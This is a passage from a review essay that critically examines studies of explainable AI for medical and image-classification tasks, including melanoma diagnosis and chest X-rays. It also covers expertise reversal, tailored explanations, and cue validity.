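where *A* is the heatmap and *H* is the outlined area. The value is close to 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Training therefore pushes the network to use the same parts of the lesion as the dermatologists, as well as to predict the same features.

The system trained with the annotations was no less accurate than an ordinary network trained without them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of nevi it classified correctly, was 81%, compared with 80% for the ordinary network.

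The system shows the name of each feature it finds and outlines the part of the image that most influenced that prediction. Chanda and colleagues chose outlines because the dermatologists advising them said a coloured heatmap hid the lesion. The text also indicates whether the evidence for the features is strong or weak.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

The researchers tested the system on 116 clinicians: 82 qualified dermatologists, 33 residents and a specialist nurse. Each judged 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. In the first round they had no help and marked the features that supported their own diagnosis. In the second they saw the system's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation.

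The clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement. Fifty-two clinicians did better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. One of the researchers wrote on Springer Nature's research community site that the team had not expected this. The result resembles what Hegdé and Bart found with artificial shapes, where explanations added nothing once people had the expert's answer.

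Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations did significantly increase clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by 12.25%, and their trust in the system's decisions, by 17.52%. Clinicians rated both on a scale from 1 to 10.

These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. Other averages in the paper imply that confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, around a quarter of a point each. The researchers probably calculated a percentage change for each image and averaged the results. With that method, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as 50%.

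Greater confidence is useful only if it helps clinicians make better decisions, and there was little sign that it did. Clinicians agreed with the system 79.5% of the time with the explanations and 77.1% without them, a small but statistically significant difference. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9% with the explanations. That increase could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that explanations helped clinicians catch the system's mistakes.

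Information about the system's uncertainty didn't seem to affect trust either. In the third round, clinicians rated their trust at 6.95 on average when the system reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it did not.

### Whether doctors trust a system that shares their reasons

The clinicians had marked their own reasons in the first round, so Chanda and colleagues could test whether clinicians trusted the system more when its reasons matched their own. The researchers looked only at cases where the clinician and the system agreed on the diagnosis, because otherwise higher trust might have reflected agreement on the diagnosis rather than on the reasons.

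Trust was slightly higher when the reasons overlapped more, with a correlation of 0.09. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas, but −0.10 for nevi. In the second round, before clinicians had seen any explanations, their trust ratings did not correlate significantly with overlap. This suggests that the explanations caused the small effect for melanomas.

The result for nevi may come from a flaw in the annotations. One dermatologist had given "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, as the reason for most of the nevi. The researchers had combined all the annotators' choices for each image, so one person's habit influenced the training data. "Melanoma simulator" became the system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many clinicians disagreed with it. A system trained on experts' reasons can thus pick up a habit that other experts don't share.

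The clinicians did not agree much with each other either. On a scale from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical features), the average overlap in reasons for the same image was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the system. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment. The system's reasons did resemble a clinician's about as much as another clinician's would, but both overlaps were fairly weak, so there may be no single set of expert reasons for a system to copy.

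### The eye-tracking study

A second study did find an improvement in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with the system's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation.

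The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the machine's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well, a significant difference. Thirty-four did better with the explanation, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The average gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to less than half an additional image classified correctly per person.

Fifty-one of the dermatologists took part online, with a webcam tracking their eyes, and improved from 77.8% to 81.0%. The other 25 wore an eye-tracking device on site and improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. The second improvement was not significant, but it was similar in size and the group was small.

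The researchers suggest several reasons why they found an improvement when the earlier study had not. The new system was more accurate (86.5%, against 81%), partly because they had also trained it on images without annotations, and it now predicted the diagnosis separately from the features. It displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, so there was less to read. The dermatologists had fewer questions to answer. The researchers made all these changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which ones mattered.

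### Why the order matters

Every dermatologist in the eye-tracking study saw the explanations in the second round, with the same images in the same order as in the first. They might therefore have improved just because they had practised the task, knew roughly how the system behaved and had already considered each lesion once. They might also have been more or less careful in the second round for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

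Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered individual lesions, although the research was on radiology images. The dermatologists could still have improved with practice, since people can get better at a task without remembering specific examples.

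Either of two designs would have solved the problem. The researchers could have randomly chosen half of the dermatologists to see the explanations in the first round. If practice helped, it would then have helped both conditions equally. Or they could have added a group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation both times. If that group had also improved by about three percentage points, the explanations would probably have contributed nothing.

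The 2024 study had the same weakness, because the explanations always came in the last of its three rounds. If repetition improves accuracy, this order favoured the explanations, yet they produced no significant gain in accuracy. Repetition could also explain some of the rise in confidence and trust, because people may become more comfortable with a task and a system they have used before.

The eye-tracking data can't show whether dermatologists used the explanations to reach their decisions. The researchers counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one point. Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, both without explanations (19.6 against 14.2) and with them (22.7 against 16.7), which suggests that they examined an image more closely when they disagreed. They also made more fixations in the round with explanations, but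 the screen then contained more to look at.

### Features that doctors can correct

An expert who uses a concept bottleneck model can read the features it predicts and correct them. Koh and colleagues had simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted features with the correct ones, which made its answers more accurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people make the corrections themselves.

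Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, some of them trainees, diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its predictions for 22 features, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each feature had a slider, and moving it immediately updated the model's diagnosis. Half of the doctors also saw heatmaps.

The doctors were right 78.3% of the time, while the model alone was right for 70% of the images. Doctors who saw heatmaps scored 81.7%, and those who didn't scored 75.0%. The difference was not significant, with only six people in each group. Every doctor saw the named features, so the study can't show whether these helped. The doctors might have scored 78% without any explanation, or without the model.

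Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes in total. Their changes generally made the features more accurate but not the model's diagnosis, and only 14 altered the diagnosis. The model named features in dermatologists' terms, but Furby and colleagues conclude that it weighted those features differently than the doctors did.

When doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, so they must have accepted some of its mistakes. When they moved a slider, they had agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model only as much as it deserved. But doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so when they already doubted the diagnosis.

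Furby and colleagues also ran an experiment with 104 lay people, which did include groups without explanations. Participants played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's named features were facts such as the total value of the player's cards. Some participants had an accurate model, and others had one the researchers deliberately made less accurate.

| Share of moves that were correct | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
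|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and named features | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The researchers report that the named features significantly improved accuracy, but they used a one-sided test. The result would fall just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. Sliders brought no clear further benefit.

This experiment provides little evidence about experts or medical images, because anyone can check the total of a hand of cards, but deciding whether a skin lesion has "scale" takes training. The dermatologists and the lay people also did different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show whether named features help experts more or less than novices.

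### Clinicians who preferred feature scores

The birdwatching results suggest that experts like explanations similar to their own. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) complicates this. In the study, 39 hospital nurses and physicians assessed explanations from a model that predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses 55 kinds of information from the patient's record, such as heart rate and laboratory results.

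Each participant considered five realistic cases and saw three explanations for each, in random order:

- **Feature scores** listed measurements with a number showing how much each one had raised or lowered the predicted risk.
- **Counterfactuals** showed which measurements would have to be different for the model to stop rating the patient as high-risk, for example a lower heart rate and higher blood pressure.
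- **Rules** gave conditions that were enough for the prediction, such as a breathing rate above 20 together with a heart rate above 92 and two other conditions.

Participants then said how far they agreed with several statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my understanding of how the model makes predictions | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
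| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Participants rated feature scores significantly higher than the other two kinds of explanation on all three statements, though only by about 0.2 points. When they rated each kind again at the end, feature scores still had the highest averages, but the differences were no longer significant.

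The nurses' and physicians' ratings are some evidence against copying experts. They gave their highest ratings to lists of features with importance scores, which the San Diego group regards as developer-centric. They rated these above counterfactuals, which resemble the contrasts that experts draw, and rules, which resemble clinical checklists.

However, Brown and colleagues did not test any explanations modelled on an expert's. Programs generated the rules and counterfactuals, and a clinician might have chosen more meaningful ones. The feature scores also had the advantage of more content. The researchers always showed the five features with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the rule or counterfactual, so the lists averaged 5.6 features, compared with 3.8 features in the counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions in the rules.

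The participants also reported their own understanding, and the study didn't test whether they could predict what the model would do. The model rated all five patients as high-risk, and a clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study couldn't show which explanation best reveals a mistake.

Besides collecting opinions, Brown and colleagues asked participants to rank the five features they considered most important for each patient, and let them change the ranking after each explanation. Participants made an average of 0.81 changes after seeing feature scores, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. Feature scores may have led to more changes because a scored list is easy to turn into a ranking, and the researchers had no correct ranking to show whether the changes were improvements.

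Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see more than one kind of explanation together, and 30 preferred short explanations that showed only the few most important feature scores.

The difference between patient records and photographs may explain why these clinicians liked feature scores while birdwatchers disliked heatmaps. Both methods show how much each part of the input mattered. But each part of a patient record has a name clinicians use, such as "respiratory rate", and a value they can interpret, whereas the pixels in a photograph have neither.

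## Whether one explanation can serve both novices and experts

Labelled arrows helped students learn to identify birds, and expert birdwatchers rated them highly. However, research on teaching suggests that a machine that explains itself like an expert may not help everyone, because guidance that helps novices can burden experts.

The bird studies can't show whether one explanation serves both groups, because the students had to learn the species while the expert birdwatchers only gave their opinions. Human experts give different explanations to different people. The radiologists in Kaufman and Kirsh's study told a colleague much less than they told a student, so a machine that copies experts also has to copy how they choose what to leave out.

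### Expertise reversal

In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps novices becomes less useful to people who know more, and may eventually make them do worse than they would without it.

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. A novice looking at a chest X-ray may have to keep track of a hazy patch, its position, an unfamiliar term and several possible causes as separate items. An explanation that connects these items saves the novice from searching for the connections.

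A radiologist has seen this combination many times and remembers it as a single item. They learn nothing new from the same explanation but still have to read it and compare it with what they already know. According to the theory, this uses up mental capacity they could have spent examining the X-ray.

A benefit that merely shrinks with experience is weak evidence for this account, because experts may gain little when they have little room to improve, as with the trained users in Hegdé and Bart's experiment. Experts doing worse with an explanation than without it would be much better evidence that the explanation burdens them.

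Another problem with comparing existing novices and experts is that they may also differ in age, motivation or ability. One experiment avoided this by creating the difference in knowledge. Researchers randomly assigned 93 students to read one of two introductions to statistical data analysis. One version had extra examples and illustrations to make it easier to understand, and its readers became the "experts". All the students then used a computer program about data analysis, with or without explanations of the results. One explanation, for instance, was that a regression coefficient shows how much the predicted value rises when the predictor rises by one point.

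The researchers found expertise reversal on a transfer test but not on a retention test. On the retention test, students had to remember things from the program, such as which method had best captured the link between coffee and alertness. On the transfer test, they had to work something out, such as a person's predicted performance after two cups of coffee, given the performance after one cup and the coefficient. Working out an answer probably requires holding more in mind than remembering one does, so this result fits the theory.

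Random assignment makes the experiment unusually good evidence that knowledge itself changes the value of an explanation. However, its "experts" had only read a better introduction, so they differed from the novices far less than a radiologist differs from a first-year student. The experiment also did not test explanations that justify a machine's classification of an image.

### The same people with familiar and unfamiliar numerals

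Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the same people as both experts and novices. They asked 96 English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland to check how a neural network had classified handwritten numerals. Half of the images showed the digits the participants had used since childhood, and half showed the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India.

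Participants first saw a standard version of each numeral. For each image, they then saw the network's answer and an explanation made up of three similar images from its training data. They rated the answer's correctness and the explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The network was wrong on 9 of the 21 images in each set, far more often than usual.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
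| Correct answers that people recognised as correct | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Mistakes that people recognised as mistakes | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of the mistakes' correctness | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for mistakes | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on each mistake | 15.4 | 15.4 |

People found it very hard to spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script, and on average they leaned slightly towards accepting them. They had the standard numerals to compare with, but they didn't know how much a handwritten numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, and they apparently couldn't learn enough about this from three similar examples. They still rated the explanations for these mistakes above the midpoint of the scale, which is another reason to be careful with novices' ratings.

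The study can't show whether explanations help novices more or less than experts, because everyone saw them throughout. Without the examples, people might have spotted even fewer mistakes in Kannada, or just as many. An earlier experiment that Ford and Keane describe included people who saw no explanations, but it used only familiar digits. Although the people in that experiment were experts at reading the digits, those who saw similar examples judged the network's mistakes to be less wrong than those who didn't.

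The explanations were not modelled on those of experts either. Someone who reads Kannada would probably point to the loop or stroke that distinguishes two numerals. An explanation like that might have given participants what they were missing, but none of them received one.

### Physicians who are not radiologists

Hospital doctors often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends when no radiologist is available. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help these doctors more than they help radiologists. The study had 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. This second group is therefore closer to intermediates than to novices.

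Each physician diagnosed eight cases, of which the researchers could use six. Each case included a short patient history, an X-ray, and advice consisting of written findings and a diagnosis. Some of the advice also came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

This advice was close in form to an expert-modelled explanation because it combined a location with findings in radiologists' language. Everyone received the findings, so the experiment tested the effect of adding the location.

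The marks improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66%, which was statistically significant, and radiologists' accuracy by 3.41%, which was not. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that explanations help less knowledgeable physicians more, although the paper's title encourages that reading. The gains differ by only 2.25 points, and the published p-values imply a margin of error of about seven points either way for that difference. The researchers' statistical models also did not test whether the effect of the marks depended on expertise.

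Radiologists had less room to improve. With marked advice labelled as coming from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. The marks seem to have helped the radiologists considerably on the hardest case, which is the opposite of what expertise reversal would predict, but this observation comes from a single X-ray.

Gaube and colleagues suggest another reason why radiologists might need the marks less. Radiologists already know where to look when they read the name of a finding, while other physicians may find the name harder to interpret than a mark on the image. If so, the label on a labelled arrow helps radiologists and the arrow helps other physicians, and the arrow is small enough for radiologists to ignore.

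Because all the advice in the experiment was correct, physicians could improve by accepting it more readily, without understanding the X-ray any better. In an earlier study by the same team, physicians often failed to reject incorrect advice. A mark that makes correct advice more persuasive might also make incorrect advice more persuasive, and non-radiologists would probably be less able than radiologists to notice the error.

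### Different heatmaps for different levels of experience

Experts may also need a different version of the same explanation. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for spinal fractures in 18 X-ray images with the help of an AI's answers and heatmaps. Half of the heatmaps highlighted small details, and half highlighted broader areas. Some clinicians saw the usual red-to-blue colours, while others saw red if the AI had detected a fracture and blue if it had not.

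Clinicians with more than five years' experience were 6.9 percentage points more accurate with detailed heatmaps than with broad ones. For less experienced clinicians, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. Colour had the opposite pattern. Less experienced clinicians were 9.7 points more accurate with the usual colours than with the red-or-blue scheme, while the difference for more experienced clinicians was 4.1 points and not significant.

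Müller concludes that people may need different visualisations depending on their expertise. That could be true, but this experiment is a weak basis for it:

- Detailed and broad heatmaps appeared on different X-rays, so some of the difference could come from the X-rays themselves.
- Clinicians who saw the usual colours also received the AI's answer in words, while the others had to infer it from the colour.
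- The researchers enlarged their small sample by resampling it before testing for significance, which makes the results look more certain than 16 people can justify. For the experienced clinicians, the observed 6.9-point difference even falls outside its own confidence interval of 8.0 to 11.9.

Everyone saw a heatmap of some kind, so the study also can't show whether heatmaps helped either group.

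Other medical studies disagree about who benefits. *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (2021), a study of microscope images of eye infections, concluded that inexperienced readers were more likely to benefit from explainable AI. In the eye-tracking study of melanoma diagnosis, dermatologists' experience had no clear link with how much the explanations helped them.

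*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) tested ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors, including residents and general oncologists, on predicting how real patients would fare. They made each prediction first alone and then with a model's prediction and scores showing how much each feature had contributed to it. For predictions of whether the disease would be controlled, sensitivity (the proportion of positive cases identified) rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the non-specialists.

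The similar gains show no sign of expertise reversal. But the doctors received the model's prediction and its explanation together, so the explanation may not have contributed to the gains in either group. The explanation was also a list of feature scores and was not modelled on how oncologists explain.

### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

Some studies compare novices and experts in AI, and their results may not apply to novices and experts in birds or X-rays. Of the heatmap studies in Müller's review, only the one on spinal fractures examined domain expertise. Two others examined AI expertise. In one, AI experts relied more on heatmaps than people with less experience did when looking for faults in a model. In the other, AI experts gained no more from heatmaps than lay people did when classifying images.

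In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Participants explored data about Titanic passengers using charts that showed how much each feature contributed to a model's predictions. They then answered ten questions about the data and the model. The novices answered 80.9% correctly and the experts 74.2%.

The people with less expertise did better with the same explanations. The researchers think the novices studied the charts thoroughly while the experts skimmed them. This may look like expertise reversal, but scores varied so much within each group that a difference of this size could easily be chance. The study also had no condition without charts and did not consider anyone's knowledge of shipwrecks. At most, it shows something about how people with different levels of machine-learning skill read a technical display.

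Knowledge of the domain and knowledge of AI can be hard to separate, even in a study of domain expertise. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated their knowledge of AI higher than the other physicians did, and participants who rated their knowledge of AI higher tended to diagnose more accurately. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) recommends that researchers report participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis separately.

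Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of AI help people understand different parts of an explanation. Someone who knows birds but not AI understands "wingbar" but may misread a heatmap or an importance score. A machine-learning engineer who has never watched birds has the opposite problem. Explanations in bird experts' terms should suit the birdwatcher better than the engineer, so a study that groups both as "non-experts" could miss a benefit or find one that applies only to the birdwatchers.

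### Why domain experts ignore explanations

In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, Simkute (2024) argues that current explanations often fail experts. The thesis draws on earlier research, a study of scientists working with AI developers, and workshops with interface designers.

Explanations can fail experts because they often require skills outside the expert's field. Simkute cites a project that gave public administrators interactive charts and diagrams. These revealed patterns people would otherwise have missed, but the administrators found the tools hard to use. Explanations also fail to match how experts reason. For example, physicians who were used to comparing a patient with past cases struggled when an AI system gave them predictions without any such cases. Experts may also ignore an explanation because it is too simple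 or repeats what they already know.

Explanations modelled on experts should avoid the first two problems, because they use the terms and arguments of the field. But this makes the third problem more likely, since an experienced birdwatcher already knows the field marks that an arrow would point to.

People can also accept a familiar argument too easily. According to Simkute, air traffic controllers were more likely to rely on automation when it matched their own intuition. An explanation that resembles an expert's own reasoning might have a similar effect, which would be a more serious problem than a little wasted reading time.

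The thesis supports tailoring explanations to experts, but it does not show that explanations modelled on human experts are unhelpful to them. Many of the explanations it discusses were technical displays that were not modelled on anyone's reasoning, and it reports no experiment comparing the effects of the same explanations on novices and experts.

### Fitting explanations to the user

The simplest way to serve different users is to let them choose the kind of explanation they get. In the 1980s and 1990s, many programs gave specialist advice using rules written with human experts, and some offered this choice. Arnold and colleagues (2006), in *The Differential Use and Effect of Knowledge-Based System Explanations in Novice and Expert Judgment Decisions*, tested such a program with 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals. The junior group made more use of definitions and of general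 guidance available before the system gave its recommendation. The senior group mostly asked for the reasons behind a recommendation after seeing it.

The difference between the explanations novices and experts choose resembles the difference between a lesson for a student and a second opinion for a colleague. But these choices reflect what people want to read and don't establish what improves their judgement. Senior professionals who consulted explanations of a recommendation were also more likely to follow it, which is useful only when the recommendation is good.

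Another approach is to estimate what each user knows and choose explanations automatically. *I-CEE* does this for people trying to predict an image classifier's answers. It first finds a set of visual concepts the classifier uses. The user then labels some images, and the program estimates how much the user relies on each concept. For instance, one user might separate objects only by colour and another only by shape.

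The program uses these estimates to simulate the user, and gives each possible training image a score:

*score(x) = g(y | x) − g(y | x, e)*

Here *g* is the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's answer *y*, first given only the image *x* and then given its heatmap *e* as well. The program selects images whose heatmaps most reduce this confidence, because these should reveal where the user's reasoning differs from the classifier's. The idea comes from research showing that people learn especially well from correcting mistakes they were confident about.

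The researchers tested the method on 100 people. Half saw 20 examples chosen by *I-CEE*, and half saw 20 chosen by an earlier method that treats all users alike. People in the first group were 11.5% better at predicting how the classifier would label road signs. The groups did not differ significantly overall for four similar species of seabird. On the six test images that the classifier got wrong, the first group predicted its answer 46.3% of the time and the second group 40.3%, but the paper reports no significance test for this.

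The experiment did not really test whether explanations should fit a person's expertise. The researchers decided in advance what users would and wouldn't know, then had participants study only two of the four categories so they would start with those gaps. Everyone in the first group therefore received explanations designed for the same imaginary user. A better test would compare people given examples chosen for them with people given examples chosen for somebody else. The researchers did this only with simulated users, who learned much more from the matching examples.

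The result for road signs may also have a simpler cause. The earlier method chose examples that covered the important features of only two of the four categories, so its users had less chance to learn about the others. Participants were learning to predict the classifier, so the study doesn't show whether tailoring would help people recognise seabirds.

### An experiment that could settle the question

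A decisive experiment would give both novices and experts either an expert-modelled explanation or one of the same length and format from another source, and measure the same outcome for everyone. A third group at each level should see the machine's answer without an explanation. Without these groups, researchers could learn which explanation was better for experts but not whether either one hindered them.

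The result to look at would be the difference between the two groups' gains:

*(novices with explanation − novices without) − (experts with explanation − experts without)*

A positive value would mean that novices gained more. For a true reversal, the experts' own gain would also have to be negative.

A difference between how much novices and experts gain from an explanation is hard to detect. If the difference were as large as the average gain across both groups, an experiment that tested each person only once would need about four times as many people to detect it as to detect the average gain. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where Gaube and colleagues couldn't recruit even the 128 physicians they wanted in each group.

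The cases would have to be hard enough for experts to make mistakes but not so hard that novices could only guess, and some of the machine's answers should be wrong. Researchers should also measure how long people take, since an explanation that burdens experts might slow them down without making them less accurate.

Researchers could use Ford and Keane's design to avoid some of these difficulties. They could recruit experienced birdwatchers in two distant regions and show all of them birds from both. Each person would be an expert on one set and much closer to a novice on the other, and each set would be familiar to half the participants. Experienced birdwatchers would still know how to look at an unfamiliar bird, so the experiment would also need people who had never watched birds.

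## Why such explanations might help

Labelled arrows helped students learn to identify birds, and cardiologists' texts helped students answer questions that went beyond what they had read, but explanations like these have rarely made experts more accurate. A theory of why expert-modelled explanations work should account for both results. Nobody seems to have set out such a theory in full, but the San Diego group's papers and the research on teaching contain five claims that could serve as its premises:

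- Experts direct attention to the right places in the right order.
- Experts name what is there, which connects it with knowledge the explainee has or can store.
- Experts choose features that are strong evidence for the answer, and contrast the answer with the likeliest mistake.
- Experts' explanations are coherent, so readers understand the situation as well as the text.
- Experts fit an explanation to what they and the listener both know.

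Some of these could be true and others false, so a study in which an expert's explanation helped doesn't confirm all five.

### Looking in the right place, in the right order

Kaufman and Kirsh argue that people who receive an explanation need to know what to look at and in what order. A radiologist explaining an X-ray moves from one region to the next, and each step prepares the listener for the following one, as in a spoken argument. A heatmap shows all its regions at once, so a novice might start anywhere and miss how the regions are connected.

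Experts look at images differently from novices. *Computational modeling of human reasoning processes for interpretable visual knowledge* (2020), a study of radiographers' eye movements, cites earlier findings that experts notice the relevant regions sooner. In its own data, experts' and novices' eyes tended to move in different patterns on the same task. But a novice who looks at the same patch of lung as an expert may still not recognise what is there.

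Showing people where to look has helped them learn in some experiments but not in others. Highlights helped people learn to recognise eye conditions and Chinese characters, but hand-drawn heatmaps that marked the right places didn't help students learn to recognise birds.

The claim about order has no direct support. Labelled arrows all appear together, so order can't explain why they worked. Researchers could test the claim by showing the same arrows one at a time, in the expert's order for some learners and in a random order for others.

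### Giving a feature a name

A term such as "ground glass" reminds a radiologist of possible causes, and Kaufman and Kirsh add that this makes it easier to search the rest of the X-ray for related signs. A first-year student who has never heard the term can't make these connections, but can still use the name to remember the hazy patch and look it up later.

Naming could therefore help experts retrieve knowledge and help novices store it, though the evidence is mostly about novices. Written descriptions helped people learn to identify rocks when researchers linked the descriptions to parts of the photograph, but not when the descriptions appeared as a caption.

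Do and Thomas (2023), in *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, found another limit on when descriptions help. In their first experiment, 392 people studied photographs of six pairs of easily confused rocks. In three pairs, an easily described feature at least partly separates the rocks. In the other three, learners have to combine several features that are hard to put into words. Descriptions helped people classify new photographs only for the first three pairs.

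In two further experiments that used only the harder pairs, the descriptions again didn't help, but learners who received them predicted higher scores for themselves. Names can make people feel that they have learned something when they haven't, which may partly explain why explanations with technical terms get good ratings.

Some useful features may not have names. Kaufman and Kirsh point out that a classifier can respond to slight changes in shading or texture that mean nothing to a person. Hegdé and Bart similarly say that radiologists learn largely from examples and often can't state their criteria precisely enough for someone else to apply them.

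The claim that technical terms help experts retrieve knowledge is plausible, but it is an inference from how radiologists talk. No study has compared experts' decisions on the same marked image with and without the technical term.

### Cue validity

The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis used the idea of cue validity in 1975 to describe how features relate to categories. The cue validity of a feature is the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has the feature:

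*cue validity = P(category | feature)*

Soltani and colleagues give the example of two similar ducks, the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye. Both have a white patch on the face, which is round in the common goldeneye and crescent-shaped in Barrow's. Suppose a lake has 1,000 males, half of each species, and an observer misjudges the shape of the patch 4% of the time.

| What the observer sees (invented numbers) | Common goldeneyes | Barrow's goldeneyes | Cue validity for common goldeneye |
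|---|---|---|---|
| A white patch on the face | 500 | 500 | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 |
| A patch that looks round | 480 | 20 | 480 / 500 = 0.96 |

The shape of the white patch distinguishes these two species. The presence of a patch would help only to tell either one from a duck with a plain face. A heatmap would highlight the same part of the head in both cases.

Cue validity also depends on how common each species is. On a lake with 900 common goldeneyes and 100 Barrow's, the white patch has a cue validity of 0.90 for the common goldeneye, but an observer could have been just as confident in guessing that species before looking. The crescent's cue validity for Barrow's falls from 0.96 to 0.73 (96/132), because the observer would see a crescent on 96 Barrow's and, by mistake, on 36 common goldeneyes.

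A feature with high cue validity is therefore worth pointing out only if it is also more common in one species than in the other. A patch that looks round occurs 24 times as often in common goldeneyes as in Barrow's on either lake, while the white patch is equally common in both species. This is why an explanation includes a contrast, and why the explainer has to know which alternative the listener might have in mind.

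### Why a network can miss a good feature

Suppose that a mark on the wing separated the two ducks as well as the face patch does. A very simple network could combine the marks in a score:

*s = a × face + b × wing*

Here *face* and *wing* are each +1 if the mark looks like a common goldeneye's and −1 if it looks like a Barrow's, and *a* and *b* are weights that the network learns. The network turns the score *s* into a probability of "common goldeneye" with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

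For a typical common goldeneye, both marks are +1. Weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 all give a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. All three networks are equally accurate, so training for accuracy alone does not favour the one that uses both marks.

Training also pushes the network less and less towards learning a second mark, because each correction to a weight in this kind of network is proportional to the remaining error. The error falls from 0.5 at the start, when the network is at chance, to 0.018 once the probability for the right answer reaches 0.982. If a larger network's random starting weights happen to make the face patch easier to learn, the corrections that would teach it the wing mark soon become about 28 times weaker.

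A student who sees only the correct names can also stop looking after finding one mark that works. If an expert points out two marks, the student can still use the other when the duck has tucked its head away and hidden one of them.

### What supports the claims about features and contrast

Do and Thomas's results for rocks support the idea that describing a feature helps learners when the feature separates the categories. It is less clear whether experts choose such features. Nobody seems to have measured the cue validity of the features that radiologists or birdwatchers mention, and Hegdé and Bart's trained experts sometimes contradicted each other about which category had the darker neck.

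Research on the order in which people study examples supports the use of contrast. Do and Thomas compared blocked study, in which people see all the examples of one type of rock before the next, with interleaved study, which mixes them. Interleaving led to better classification in all three experiments. A common explanation is that interleaving draws attention to differences between similar categories. But it also spaces out the examples of each category, which can improve memory by itself, so the benefit may not come entirely from contrast.

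In the San Diego bird experiment, every group learned the species in confusable pairs, so even students who saw no explanation could learn from the contrast. The arrows must therefore have helped by making the contrast more explicit or in some other way. Expert birdwatchers liked heatmaps altered to show contrast, but these didn't significantly improve their identifications.

### Understanding the situation as well as the text

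Lachner and Nückles base their case for coherence on a theory by the psychologist Walter Kintsch, in which readers form two representations of a text. The text base contains the ideas in the text and the links between them, and readers build it by paraphrasing sentences and connecting them. The situation model is an understanding of what the text is about, and readers have to add their own knowledge to build it.

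For example, a text might explain that an infected heart valve can shed small clots, which block blood vessels. A student with a good text base can repeat this, while one with a good situation model can also work out that a clot might reach the brain and cause a stroke, even if the text never mentions the brain.

If coherence mainly helps readers build a situation model, it should improve transfer more than memory for facts. Lachner and Nückles found this pattern when they compared cardiologists' explanations with those of medical students.

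They also expected readers of the cardiologists' texts to make more connections between different parts of the text, but the difference was small and not significant. They suggest that the cardiologists left out details while the students left out connections, so both groups of readers had gaps to fill. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

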